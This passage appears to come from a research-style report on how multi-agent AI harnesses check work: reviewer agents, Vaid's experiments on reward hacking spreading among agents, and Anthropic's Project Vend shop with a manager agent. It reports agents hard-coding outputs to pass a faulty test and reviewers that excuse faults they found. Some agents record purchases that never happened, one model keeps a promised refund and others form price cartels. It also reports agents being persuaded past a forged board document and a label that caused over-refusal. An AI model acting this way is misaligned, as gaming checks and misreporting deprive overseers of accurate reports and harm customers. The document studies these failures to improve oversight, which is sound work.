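A lead can check a great deal without reading everything. Suppose five reports total 10,000 tokens, and each makes ten important claims and points to a 300-token passage for each one. Opening all 50 passages adds 15,000 tokens, for a total of 25,000. Because the lead can go back to the sources, Tran and Kiela's argument that it can know no more than its summaries contain no longer applies in full. The lead can also compare the passages and notice when several workers cite the same page.

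These references help the lead check what a worker included, but not what it missed. To catch the outdated list of board members, the lead would need the date of the page and a note that the current site had failed to load. A worker that doesn't realise the failure matters may not mention it, so the lead should probably use the brief to ask for failed searches and unanswered questions as well as findings.

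More reporting can also do harm. Anthropic's early research agents distracted each other with excessive updates. In Hu's tests, the "unverified" label made some models refuse legitimate requests along with risky ones. Yang and colleagues warn that if developers reward agents only for avoiding false claims, the agents may leave out real progress or hedge every claim, and a lead can't set priorities if every claim has the same warning. They suggest concentrating checks on the claims that decide what someone will accept, merge or deploy. They have not tested whether reports that include their evidence lead to better decisions.

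## Reviewers that find faults and approve anyway

A harness has three ways to check a worker's claim that it has finished. The worker can judge its own work, another agent can judge it, or the harness can run a test whose result doesn't depend on any model's judgment. For a program that sorts numbers, the worker might reread its code and declare it correct, or a reviewer might read the code and agree. A test would run the program on 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3.

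Developers prefer tests when they are available. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, classified 50 published recipes for agents that repeat a task until it passes a check. Half rely mainly on a deterministic test, another fifth on a fixed rule such as a required file format, and 11 on a model's judgment. Macedo warns developers not to treat a model's judgment as a test result.

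### Agents that pass their own tests

Programming agents often write tests for their own code, but a worker that has misunderstood the task can build the same misunderstanding into its tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, the agent's own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the benchmark's hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so passing the agent's own tests was almost no evidence that the code worked.

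Another 367 stages ended with a self-test failing, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before it started. Some of these excuses may have been right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests. But the agents usually made them without checking whether the test had already been failing.

An undetected mistake also harms the work that follows. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models 280 chains of 20 programming requests. Each request arrived in a fresh conversation and built on the code left by earlier ones. The agents completed 66% to 84% of the individual requests, depending on the model, but only 51% of the chains ended with everything working. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code.

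Cuadron and Gupta then sent a message after each failed request saying only that it had failed, and allowed one attempt at repair. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Models could not have reliably supplied that message themselves. When five models, four of them from the original ten, judged finished code without knowing who had written it, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Having a second agent judge the code therefore does little if that agent only gives an opinion.

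### Anthropic's builder and reviewer

The Anthropic engineer who designed the application-building harness wanted a reviewer that would use the program. *Harness design for long-running application development*, the company's March 2026 account, reports that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine quality. The engineer therefore assigned building and judging to separate agents. The idea came from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones.

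The first trial was web page design. Both agents received four criteria:

- design quality, meaning whether the page feels like a coherent whole
- originality
- craft, which covers spacing, contrast and other technical basics
- functionality

The first two criteria counted most because Claude already did well on the others. The engineer also gave the reviewer examples with detailed scores, so that its judgments would match the engineer's taste. The reviewer opened the live page in a browser, took screenshots, scored each criterion and wrote a critique. The builder then revised the page or started again. For a Dutch art museum, the builder spent nine rounds on a conventional dark page, then discarded it and made a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms.

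A run took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours. Scores generally rose before levelling off, though the engineer sometimes liked a middle version better than the last. Even the first version, made before the reviewer had given any feedback, was better than what Claude produced without the criteria, so part of the improvement came from telling the builder what good work looks like.

For whole applications, the engineer added a planner, and all three agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The reviewer used Playwright, software that operates a web browser, to click through the running program as a user would. It also tested the server's responses and the contents of the database. It then scored each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below its threshold, the sprint failed and the builder received detailed notes on what to fix.

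A single agent built the retro game maker in 20 minutes for $9, while the full harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's application looked plausible, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the keyboard. The engineer could play in the harness's version until a wall too high to jump over blocked the way.

The reviewer had found faults that would have annoyed users. A tool for filling a rectangle placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging. The delete key did not remove a character's starting point, because the code required two conditions and clicking it met only one. A command to reorder animation frames failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), a talk by two Anthropic staff about the same harness, adds that the code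 behind this last fault had passed its unit tests, which check pieces of a program separately.

The comparison is less informative about the value of review than it looks. Anthropic reports only one run of each kind, and $200 would have paid for about 22 runs by the single agent. We don't know whether any of those runs would have worked, or what the single agent would have done if given six hours.

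### Noticing a fault and letting it pass

The reviewer was less strict at first. In early runs, the engineer saw it find real problems, then "talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal" and approve the work. Prabaker and Wilson describe the same habit as deferring bugs when the reviewer should have required a fix. The early reviewer tested the obvious actions but skipped unusual cases, so it missed subtler bugs.

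Superficial testing and excusing faults are separate weaknesses. A superficial test is close to *rubber-stamping*, which means approving work without a check that could have led to refusal. A reviewer that excuses a fault has done a real check and has the evidence it needs to refuse. For example, it might find that a level editor loses the user's drawing when the window closes, but approve the editor because users can save first, the rest works well, and someone can fix the problem later. Better tools for finding bugs wouldn't help this reviewer, because it would excuse the additional bugs too.

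Hard thresholds don't fully solve this, because the reviewer also sets the scores. Once it has decided that a bug is minor, it can give functionality a passing mark. A specific criterion leaves less room for such leniency. For example, the contract for the level editor required that users be able to select and delete starting points, so the reviewer only had to judge whether they could. According to Prabaker and Wilson, precise criteria also lead to more useful criticism, since a builder can act on a specific failure more easily than on a general complaint.

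The engineer tuned the reviewer by reading its logs, looking for verdicts that differed from the engineer's own, and changing the prompt to address them. After several rounds, the reviewer's grading seemed reasonable. Anthropic doesn't report how many sprints the reviewer wrongly approved before or after the tuning, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The engineer found this much easier than making the builder critical of its own work. Prabaker thinks this is because criticizing takes less skill than building, just as a diner can notice flaws in a meal without being able to cook a better one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the builder and reviewer are the same model and should be equally able to criticize. Prabaker and Wilson also suggest that an agent rejects an approach more readily when another agent has put the work into it.

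Even after tuning, the reviewer missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features that it had not tried. Changing its prompt could not help it catch every fault. When the harness later built a music program, the reviewer could operate the controls but could not hear the music, which the people who listened thought was poor.

### When a review is worth its cost

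The music program came from the simpler harness without sprints, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Its reviewer, which tested only finished builds, sent the work back twice:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hr 7 min | $71.08 |
| Three reviews | 25 min | $10.39 |
| Two rounds of further building | 1 hr 13 min | $42.77 |
| Total | 3 hr 50 min | $124.70 |

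Reviewing took 8% of the money, but acting on the reviews took another 34%. After the second build, the reviewer found functional faults. The record button changed state without capturing any sound, and users couldn't split a clip or change its length by dragging.

Still, the engineer found that the reviewer mattered less with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5. The applications were at the limit of what Opus 4.5 could build, and the reviewer caught significant problems throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more of the work reliably by itself, so the reviewer was an unnecessary expense on those parts, though it still helped on the parts that remained difficult for the builder. The engineer concluded that a reviewer is worth its cost when the task goes beyond what the current model does reliably alone.

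A rough formula makes the tradeoff clearer. Let $p$ be the chance that the builder leaves a serious fault, and $d$ the chance that the reviewer finds such a fault and insists on a repair. Let $L$ be the loss if the fault stays in, $F$ the cost of repairing it and $R$ the cost of the review. Ignoring delays and false alarms, the review pays for itself if

$$p\,d\,(L-F) > R.$$

The first review of the music program cost $3.24, and the building that followed cost $36.89. Suppose a serious fault would cost the user $100 and the reviewer catches half of such faults. The review is then worth running if the builder leaves a serious fault more than about 10% of the time. A better model lowers that probability, $p$, while the cost of the review, $R$, stays much the same, as happened with Opus 4.6. A lenient reviewer lowers $d$, the share of serious faults caught. If it excuses four out of five of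 the faults it finds, $d$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the review is worth running only if the builder leaves a serious fault more than half the time.

The loss $L$ also depends on how much later work builds on the result. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, one unnoticed failure made the next request much more likely to fail, so an early check protects the work that follows. Anthropic's single review at the end made sense for one application that took four hours. It would be riskier for a long series of requests, even with much newer models, since Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten models, completed 67% of the chains.

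Outside checks had a downside there too. The message about a failed request raised completion by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. But it also increased, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which a previously working test broke, evidently because some of the repairs damaged something else.

### Cursor's mix of reviewers

Cursor tried to improve review by varying what its reviewers saw. In the system that rebuilt SQLite, Lin experimented with giving a reviewer the worker's full transcript, only the worker's output, or only the codebase. Cursor also tried running reviewers on different models from the workers.

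Each view has a weakness. A reviewer that reads the transcript can see an error message that the worker ignored, but it also sees the worker's reasons for ignoring it, which may persuade a lenient reviewer. A reviewer that sees only the output doesn't see those reasons, but it also misses the error message. A reviewer that sees only the codebase may notice that two workers built the same component, but it doesn't know what either of them was supposed to do.

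Lin claims that no single kind of review catches everything, but that reviews with different weaknesses catch more together, much as a self-driving car can be reliable without any perfect component. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 40% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault only $0.4^3 = 6.4\%$ of the time. If they all miss the same faults, 40% still get through.

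False alarms add up as well. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound work and any one of them can block it, the three together block up to 27%. Lin gives no figures for the separate kinds of review, so Cursor's tests don't show where its reviewers fell between these extremes. Lin calls review a good use of computation because it costs much less than the work it examines. That was true of Anthropic's music program only if the cost of repairs is left out.

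*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) studied how evidence affects weaker models that review the work of stronger ones. Organising the evidence from an agent's run made it easier to read. But when nobody had checked that evidence, reviewers caught more defects and also rejected more correct work, so they seem to have become stricter without becoming much better at telling good work from bad. The most common defects were omissions, such as a missing branch in the code, which reviewers can easily overlook because every line that is present may be correct.

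Many reviewers can also make the same mistake together. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The agents included reviewers whose only job was to attack such claims. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

### Errors that agents noticed and ignored

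Weak checking was already a common problem in 2025. Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures in 1,642 runs of multi-agent systems into 14 types, grouped under bad specifications, poor coordination and poor verification. Poor verification accounted for 23.5% of the failures, made up of stopping too early (6.2%), checking none or only part of the work (8.2%), and checking it wrongly (9.1%).

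Many of the systems had an agent to verify the work. One verifier confirmed that a chess program compiled but never tested whether it followed the rules of chess. Adding a check of the program against its overall purpose improved task success by 15.6%. The 23.5% probably understates how much better checking could help, because a good reviewer would also catch some of the failures that began with a bad specification. The models in these runs are now very old, so the figures are best read as a baseline.

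In a later study, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had instances of Claude read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems in full. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, some message or observation contradicted the error before the run failed. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those cases, or about 63% of all the failed runs.

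In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, set in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, even though its screen had shown the mistake twice.

In 31% of the runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but the response never removed the error. The figure overstates the problem because the sample contained only failed runs. Runs in which an agent flagged an error and fixed it would mostly have succeeded and been left out. The pattern still resembles that of Anthropic's early reviewers. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists it among verification failures as "detection without consequence".

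### What other agents learn from a verdict

A verdict can also affect agents besides the one whose work was reviewed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments to test what happens when agents see a teammate's cheating accepted or rejected. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round of the longer experiments.

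Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. For instance, a test might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. The instructions prohibited code that treated test inputs specially and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. It could also cheat, for example by writing code that returned 5 whenever the inputs were 2 and 2.

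In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. In most of them, the harness labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. It therefore accepted the cheats and rejected the correct solutions. These are the main results for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that made up about 80% of the agents:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
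|---|---|
| No team and no record | 7% |
| An empty record, plus the rule that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The effect of acceptance is very large, but part of it could come from the sentence that told agents how acceptance worked. When Vaid gave single agents that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing any teammate's code. Of the 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't given the sentence, 4 cheated.

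Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. They often cited it in their written reasoning and copied the identical cheat less often when it wasn't labelled as accepted. The cheat also showed them how to pass, since it was the only code in the record that did. This would explain why most agents copied a cheat even when the automatic label was "rejected". The note about the audit also said that the cheating teammate had been penalised, but two thirds of agents still copied the cheat.

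In the experiment with an AI reviewer, the automatic test, which can't be persuaded to be lenient, would have accepted all 172 cheats. The reviewer approved only 1. Even so, 59 of the 172 workers (34%) who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. It isn't clear how many of them the rejected cheat influenced, because this experiment had no group with an empty record, and in the earlier team experiment 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work.

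Warnings helped most when they came before the harness accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one the harness had accepted. This is another reason to worry about a reviewer that lists a program's faults and approves it anyway, since other agents will read its warnings together with the approval.

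The cheating carried over to new work within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. Starting each worker with a clean context window therefore gives some protection, as long as the cheat isn't in the shared files.

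Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Where honest agents posted warnings, cheating was at 12% after three rounds.

Other OpenAI models also cheated more when the record contained one accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That resistance may not hold for all Claude models, since another 2026 study that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

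All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, so the rates don't indicate how often this happens in ordinary use. The faulty test also put agents under unusual pressure because it made honest success impossible. Mawer (2026) ran a much smaller and less formal trial, reported in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, by planting an approved test hack in a code repository and running Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the hack, but it never removed it either.

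Vaid recommends that a harness accept code only after it passes hidden tests, that warnings reach the team before acceptance, and that honest agents have a way to get an acceptance reversed. Deleting rejected work from the shared record might also help, but Vaid has not tested this.

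## A manager agent in a small business

Software can't check most decisions in a shop, such as whether a customer deserves a refund, so an agent that supervises a shopkeeper has to rely mostly on judgment. Anthropic tried this arrangement in 2025 with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In the second phase of their experiment, Project Vend, one instance of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices and another acted as its boss.

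### The shop before it had a manager

A single agent ran the shop in the first phase, in the spring of 2025. In its San Francisco office, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the workplace chat service Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop.

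Claudius lost money, largely because it was too generous. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, then sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

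In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, Petersson blames the model's training as a helpful assistant. A helpful assistant says yes when a customer asks for something free. Andon Labs therefore added a second agent to keep track of Claudius and told the second agent to put profit first.

### Seymour Cash's targets and approvals

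The new agent, Seymour Cash, had the title of CEO. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), it had the same underlying model as Claudius, which by then ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. Seymour had a tool for setting goals, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a shared Slack channel. Under Seymour's rules, Seymour had to approve all financial decisions, and prices with a margin below 50% were not allowed.

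In one message, Seymour congratulates Claudius on the day's revenue and reports progress toward a quarterly target of $15,000. The message lists revenue so far as $2,649.20 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25, but the gap should be $12,350.80. Seymour made this small mistake even though it was the agent in charge of the shop's finances.

Anthropic reports the following figures for the period after Seymour arrived:

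| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Discounts | down about 80% |
| Items given away | down by half |
| Refunds | tripled |
| Store credits | doubled |
| Requests for lenient treatment that Seymour refused | over 100 |
| Requests for lenient treatment that Seymour approved | about eight times as many |

The improvements in the first two rows may not have saved the shop money overall, because a refund or store credit gives up the whole price and can cost more than a discount. Suppose the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 each month, at a total cost of $300. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, it would give 20 discounts and 30 refunds, which cost $340. Anthropic doesn't publish the actual amounts, and some of the extra refunds may reflect a busier shop. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite its CEO.

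The wording of Seymour's rules may have encouraged the switch. A refund doesn't break a rule about margins, because the original sale was at full price. An agent could therefore please a customer without breaking the rule by selling at the approved price and returning the money later.

### What a refusal rate of one in nine means

If Seymour approved eight requests for every one it refused, its refusal rate was

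$$\frac{1}{1+8}=\frac{1}{9}\approx 11\%.$$

With over 100 refusals, Claudius must have made more than about 900 requests.

This rate alone can't show that Seymour was approving requests without examining them. Suppose that 100 of 900 requests were unreasonable and the rest came from customers whose orders had arrived late or broken. A manager that examined every request and refused exactly those 100 would refuse one in nine. So would a manager that refused every ninth request without reading it, but it would stop only about 11 of the 100 unreasonable requests. To tell which kind of manager Seymour was closer to, someone would have to read a sample of requests, decide which ones deserved a refusal, and compare how often Seymour refused those with how often it refused the others. Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

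Claudius also chose which requests to send. If it learned that Seymour refused plain discounts, it might have stopped asking for them, leaving even a strict manager little to refuse. The large drop in discounts fits this explanation, but it would also fit a manager that had told Claudius to stop offering discounts and then approved almost anything else.

Backlund's description of the conversations is stronger evidence of leniency. Seymour was tough about margins at first, but when Claudius said that a customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, Seymour would agree to make an exception. Their views converged as they talked. Seymour resembled the early reviewer in Anthropic's software harness, which noticed real faults and then talked itself into approving the work. In the shop, the worker could also argue its case directly to the manager.

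Disobedience doesn't seem to have been the problem. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a deployment that matches Project Vend, with two agents running daily operations and a third as CEO. Over months of the agents working together, Andon Labs had not seen an operations agent try to overrule or sidestep the CEO's decisions. Claudius had no need to sidestep Seymour if it could usually get approval by asking.

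### The onion contract

A product engineer asked Claudius about a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither Claudius nor Seymour objected. Seymour looked up wholesale suppliers and drafted the terms itself, for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If the market price had risen by then, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it had fallen, the engineer would pay the shop.

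Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts. Seymour cancelled the plan and apologised for the "initial overreach".

Few human managers would know about that law, so missing it is a fairly weak sign of bad oversight. The business mistake is harder to excuse. If onions had risen to $0.90 a pound, the shop would have owed the customer $100, and Seymour's terms included no fee for taking on this risk. An agent told to put profit first should have noticed the missing fee. But Seymour had moved from approving deals to designing one, and no other agent was responsible for checking Seymour.

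### Nights of mutual praise

Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents, Seymour and Claudius, had been chatting all night. One exchange drifted from business to "eternal transcendence". Seymour announced an "ultimate final achievement" of $527 in just under 13 hours, plus an "infinite pipeline" across four continents, although the shop had machines in only three cities, two in the United States and one in Britain. Claudius called this the absolute pinnacle of achievement and repeated the figures as its own summary.

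Andon Labs found that messages between agents were consistently wordier and less professional than messages to customers. In a milder example from its safety report, a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, and an operations agent replied that the idea could bring in over $500 a month with "zero risk". The CEO agent congratulated the worker, repeated the figure and called the plan an "empire transformation" without asking where the figure came from.

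The CEO agent could also become alarmed on its own. When customers were waiting for refunds that Andon Labs staff handled by hand, and the staff were slow to respond, the agent filled its reasoning with capitalized text about nuclear annihilation and created many useless notes and tasks. Andon Labs warns that in extreme cases, agents in this state stop using their tools efficiently.

Petersson suggests that hours of conversation fill each agent's context window with the other's messages, leaving less room for outside facts, and that the agents then drift back toward the eager-assistant behavior they learned in training. If this hypothesis is right, the drift is especially bad for oversight, because a manager that has spent the night congratulating its worker has a context full of praise and may be more likely to approve the worker's next request. Anthropic eventually stopped the rambling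 with more forceful prompts.

### The election of a human CEO

Before Seymour started as CEO, Andon Labs had Claudius hold a vote on what to name it. One participant convinced Claudius that Tim Cook had agreed that every Apple employee backed one suggested name, which then received 164,000 votes.

An employee named Mihir suggested the name "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for it, and then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius lost track of what the vote was about and announced that Mihir himself was the new CEO. The people running the experiment had to take back control and give the job to Seymour.

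This episode tests Claudius more than Seymour, but it exposes a weakness in any such hierarchy. A manager's approval protects the business only if the worker correctly identifies the manager. Claudius relied on chat messages to decide who its manager was, so a customer who could win an argument could gain the power to approve requests. The harness could have prevented this by fixing the manager's identity in software that Claudius couldn't change.

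### Forged board papers at The Wall Street Journal

Anthropic's employees grew tired of trying to trick Claudius, so the company put a vending machine in a newsroom. Joanna Stern's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes three weeks of the trial, which started in mid-November.

The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7 without a manager. Claudius refused a request for a PlayStation 5 while only a few people were in the Slack channel, but nearly 70 journalists later joined. One reporter, Katherine Long, persuaded it over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced two hours of free goods. It then set every price to zero after another journalist cited a fake company rule. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, which it gave away, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Stern had to approve each purchase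 in this version, but human approval didn't prevent these losses either, presumably because Stern wanted to see what would happen.

After a week, Anthropic switched to a version with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour as manager. Claudius could now place orders of up to $80 by itself. Seymour stopped the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests.

Long then produced a forged document stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" among the newspaper's staff. Long also forged the minutes of a board meeting, according to which the board had suspended Seymour's authority to approve decisions, along with all for-profit sales. The agents handled the minutes in three steps:

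1. Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and called them a fraud attempt.
2. Seymour told Claudius to get one of four named people to confirm the meeting, and to accept no instructions based on the minutes until then.
3. The two agents kept discussing the matter, Seymour accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything became free again.

This is the clearest failure of oversight in Project Vend, because the worker had already recognised the forgery and reported it to its manager, and the manager had chosen a sensible check. Stern mentions no confirmation from any of the four people, so the agents seem to have argued themselves out of a correct conclusion without new evidence.

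Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window had filled up, making it easier to lose track of its goals and rules. Anthropic's Logan Graham added that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. Either could have contributed, but the design also made the failure easy. Seymour's demand for confirmation existed only as a message in the conversation, so later messages could outweigh it. If the harness had blocked zero prices until one of the four people pressed a button, the agents could not have set them on their own, however their discussion ended.

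### Mistakes that people stopped

People caught other bad decisions in Andon Labs' deployments. After an employee reported shoplifting in Anthropic's office, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Claudius did not say that the hire would need the CEO's approval until another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

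In a more serious case, someone created a Slack profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and convinced an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent saw only users' names, so it couldn't tell the two accounts apart. No order went out, because a person still had to complete every purchase. Human review also stopped an email in which an agent asked MIT to license algorithms to a business that sold snacks.

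Sometimes a question was enough to make an agent correct its mistake. One agent launched a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck, and sold $50,000 in store credit for $1,000. When someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 in revenue. It then asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. Andon Labs reports that such reminders about profit and feasibility worked well to counter customers' requests. Seymour's job was to give the same reminders, so it probably matters that the people who did this well were not open to hours of persuasion by the agent.

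Andon Labs also runs *oversight agents* alongside the shopkeepers. These agents read overlapping sections of the shopkeepers' messages and report clear misbehavior to the company's staff. They don't take part in the conversation, so the shopkeeper can't persuade them. But they see too little context to verify many claims, such as whether an order has shipped, so a reasoning model later rereads the records in larger pieces. Andon Labs doesn't say how many problems either method found.

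### What Anthropic credits for the profits

Anthropic counts mandatory procedures among its most effective changes, and describes this as rediscovering that "bureaucracy matters". It began prompting Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a customer who requested a new product. Prices went up and promised waits got longer, but both became more realistic.

Better tools made the procedures possible. The inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, a web browser let it compare suppliers, and a customer database tracked orders. Claudius could also create payment links and collect money before ordering anything, which made it harder for a customer to request an expensive item and never pay.

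A procedure of this kind adds a fact that doesn't depend on either agent's opinion. If a tungsten cube costs $60 and Claudius is about to offer it for $50, the inventory system shows a $10 loss, regardless of how deserving the customer is. By contrast, Seymour often relied on Claudius's account of the customer when approving a request, so both agents decided from much the same information.

The other addition Anthropic considers a success is Clothius, an agent that designed and sold custom merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls. Anthropic attributes this partly to a clear division of roles, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the stress balls were the best-selling product, with a margin above 40%, while the shop's branded hats lost about 50%. Clothius even made some tungsten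 cubes profitable, with help from a laser engraver that Andon Labs bought to avoid paying for engraving elsewhere.

Of the two extra agents, Clothius used special tools to do work that Claudius would otherwise have had to do, and Seymour gave a second opinion on Claudius's work. Anthropic suspects that this second opinion was worth little because Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as might be expected of two instances of the same model.

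### Why the experiment can't isolate the manager's effect

Anthropic switched models, added tools, rewrote prompts and opened new locations between the shop's losses in the spring and its profits in the autumn. It says there was no clear boundary between the two phases because it kept adjusting the system throughout. Many of the employees who were the shop's customers also stopped pressing for deals. Any of these changes could have raised profits without a manager.

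According to The Decoder's description of Anthropic's chart, the shop had heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady weekly profits from October. In late August, Andon Labs wrote that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit at any of its seven machines, despite regular help from its staff. Seymour, the CEO agent, had been working for months by then, so its arrival didn't make the shop profitable by itself. The same is probably true of Clothius, if it was the second operations agent in that report. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, just before the profitable weeks began, so the better model is a plausible cause.

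Despite these clues, Seymour may have been useful, because the losses might have been larger without it. The 80% drop in discounts comes from comparing two periods, and better prompts also reduced Claudius's discounts, so Seymour may not have caused all of it. Anthropic's praise for procedures is likewise a judgment based on watching the shop closely rather than on a controlled test.

Anthropic had machines in several cities, so it could have run a fairer test by giving only some of them a manager and using the same model and tools in both groups. Or it could have switched Seymour off in alternate weeks. The most useful measure would have been the total value of discounts, gifts, refunds and credits, so that an agent couldn't improve its score by replacing one with another.

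### Project Vend in 2026

By the time of the Latent Space interview in 2026, Andon Labs had moved both agents to a newer Sonnet model. Seymour now handled new projects, such as selling a mystery box, and Claudius handled daily requests. This was closer to the division of labour that Anthropic had praised in Clothius. Claudius had also become better at avoiding quotes that were too low, so Backlund thought it had less need of a strict boss.

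The new arrangement also had problems. In one case, when the agents were deciding which of them should buy an item from Amazon, Seymour told Claudius to leave the purchase to Seymour. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until the order had gone through. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had not followed its orders and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job. Carlini's compiler agents avoided this kind of collision by claiming each task before starting it.

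By June, Petersson said the machine at Anthropic was doing so well after six months that it had become a little boring, and doubted that people could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Petersson gave no profit figures to support this, and Andon Labs sells such tests to AI companies. Backlund also said that the company had done too little to explore different arrangements of agents.

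Newer models may need a different kind of manager. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and never sent it, after reasoning that every dollar mattered. When several agents competed, Opus 4.6 also formed price cartels with its rivals. The founders saw similar behavior in the Claude models that followed, but almost never in recent models from OpenAI and Google. A manager that pushes for profit is a sensible check on an agent that gives everything away, but it could make an agent that already behaves like Opus 4.6 worse.

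Andon Labs also tested an agent called Vendo on about 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune*, who asked it to buy supplies for a conference. One editor forged a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff, and Vendo rejected it. That is a better result than at The Wall Street Journal, but one forged letter is a much easier test than a long campaign by a determined reporter. Vendo did worse with the ordinary work, losing track of several orders and recording items as bought when they weren't. A manager that relied on its notes would have thought the job was done. Vendo then ordered everything the night before the conference.

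### Two businesses in which agents manage people

In 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. In each one, according to Lichtenberg, a lead agent acts as chief executive, and subagents handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. The lead also manages human employees. Andon Labs formally employs the San Francisco staff and guarantees their pay, so that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone.

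The shop, Andon Market, opened in April. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that its lead agent, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely.

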